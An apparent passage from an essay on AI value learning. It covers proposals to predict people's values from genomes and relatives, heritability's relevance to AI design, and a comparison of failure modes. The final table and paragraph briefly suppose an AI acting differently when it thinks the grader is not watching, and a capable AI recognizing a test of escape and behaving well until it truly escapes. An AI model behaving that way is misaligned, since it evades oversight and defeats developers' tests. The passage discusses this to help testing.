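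Miller's proposals are instead about how an AI could find out what a particular person values. In *The heritability of human values*, he expects advanced AI systems to have access to the genomes of the people they deal with most and to use them to predict those people's values. He also suggests starting from the known values of a person's relatives and using genetic links between values to fill in gaps. For instance, a person's consumer tastes might help predict their politics.

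DNA currently offers little help with this. Miller conceded in 2022 that there were no very good DNA studies of political, religious or moral values. If common variants account for 10 percent of the variation in a value, as they do for personality, even a perfect score based on them would correlate with it at only √0.10, or 0.32. The table shows how often various kinds of information would correctly predict whether someone is above or below average, assuming bell-shaped distributions:

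share correct = ½ + arcsin(correlation)/π

| Information | Correlation with the value | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| A DNA score that explains 0.5% of the variation | 0.07 | 52% |
| A perfect score from common variants | 0.32 | 60% |
| A sibling's answers | 0.30 | 60% |
| An identical twin's answers | 0.50 | 67% |
| The person's own answers a few years earlier | 0.80 | 80% |

The DNA score in the first row is slightly better than the one that predicted children's discounting. The correlations for relatives come from the invented survey of religious attachment. Asking the person is more accurate and less intrusive. An AI can also predict people's politics from their shopping habits without knowing their genomes, because it needs only the correlation between the two.

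Miller expects sequencing to become so cheap that companies could request genomes in their standard terms or offer discounts for them. A commenter replied that a few megabytes from someone's social media profiles might be more informative, since they also reflect experience. The commenter also expected laws to limit the use of genetic data. DNA also raises a privacy problem because one person's genome contains information about their siblings and children, who may not have agreed to share it. Predicting a person's values from those of relatives raises the same problem.

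Miller also asks which values are authentic. Suppose an AI finds that a man's values differ sharply from those his genes and family predict. He may have reasoned his way past his inherited inclinations, or propaganda may have turned him against them. Miller leaves open whether the AI should give more weight to his predicted values or his present ones.

A mismatch between someone's stated values and those predicted from their DNA is weak evidence that they have been manipulated or that the stated values aren't really theirs. Even if a genetic score captured the effects of common variants perfectly, about 29 percent of people would differ from their predicted value by more than one standard deviation without anyone manipulating them. There is also no special reason to treat the predicted values as the person's real ones. If the woman at Mass has a high score for devotion only because of her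 weak lungs, her faith is no more authentic than a healthy convert's. Evidence of deception or coercion would be a better reason to doubt someone's stated values, and an AI could look for that without their DNA.

### Does a designer need to know about heritability?

Another commenter on *The heritability of human values* considered heritability "basically not relevant" to debates about nature and nurture, because it is only a ratio of variances. Byrnes disagreed and listed several questions that heritability studies help to answer. The commenter then explained that the remark was mainly about interventions, because a heritability estimate is little help in predicting the effect of a new one.

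Heritability estimates for human values give AI designers little guidance. Shard theory, for example, is compatible with a heritability of 30 or 60 percent, so neither figure gives a designer who follows the theory a reason to change a design. Twin studies also cannot provide a list of drives to copy, because they miss any drive that everyone has equally. A designer would learn more from an experiment that changed one reward and measured the effect on later values.

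Family studies can still help designers avoid mistakes. Values change after children leave home, so a designer should not assume that a good upbringing fixes them for life. Nor should a designer expect identical rewards to produce identical values, since identical twins often disagree. Both findings are reasons to test an AI in new surroundings and to repeat its training, and neither depends on an exact heritability estimate.

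### How the proposals compare

The proposals differ in how much they settle before learning starts, and so in where developers should look for trouble.

| Proposal | Fixed in advance | Left to learning | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like social drives | Rewards for others' happiness and approval | Whom to care about and which virtues to take pride in | Concern for the wrong beings, or kindness that fades as the AI gains power |
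| A different reward function | A reward aimed at a chosen goal | Concepts, plans and the goals that the reward strengthens | High reward with results nobody wanted |
| Timing and context | Simple rewards and a schedule for giving them | Most of the content of values | Different values from repeated runs, or values that fail in new situations |
| Text and written principles | Training texts, principles and a grader | How to interpret the principles and whether to follow them unobserved | Behavior that changes with beliefs about the grader |
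| Prediction from genes and relatives | An initial guess about each person | Corrections from what the person says and does | An AI that trusts its guess over the person |

Developers can already look for some of these failures by repeating a training run or changing what a model believes about its grader. It is harder to test whether an AI's kindness would fade as it gained power, because an AI in a laboratory has little real power and may know it. Developers can simulate a situation in which the AI seems to have escaped all control, but a capable AI might recognize the simulation and behave well until it had really escaped.
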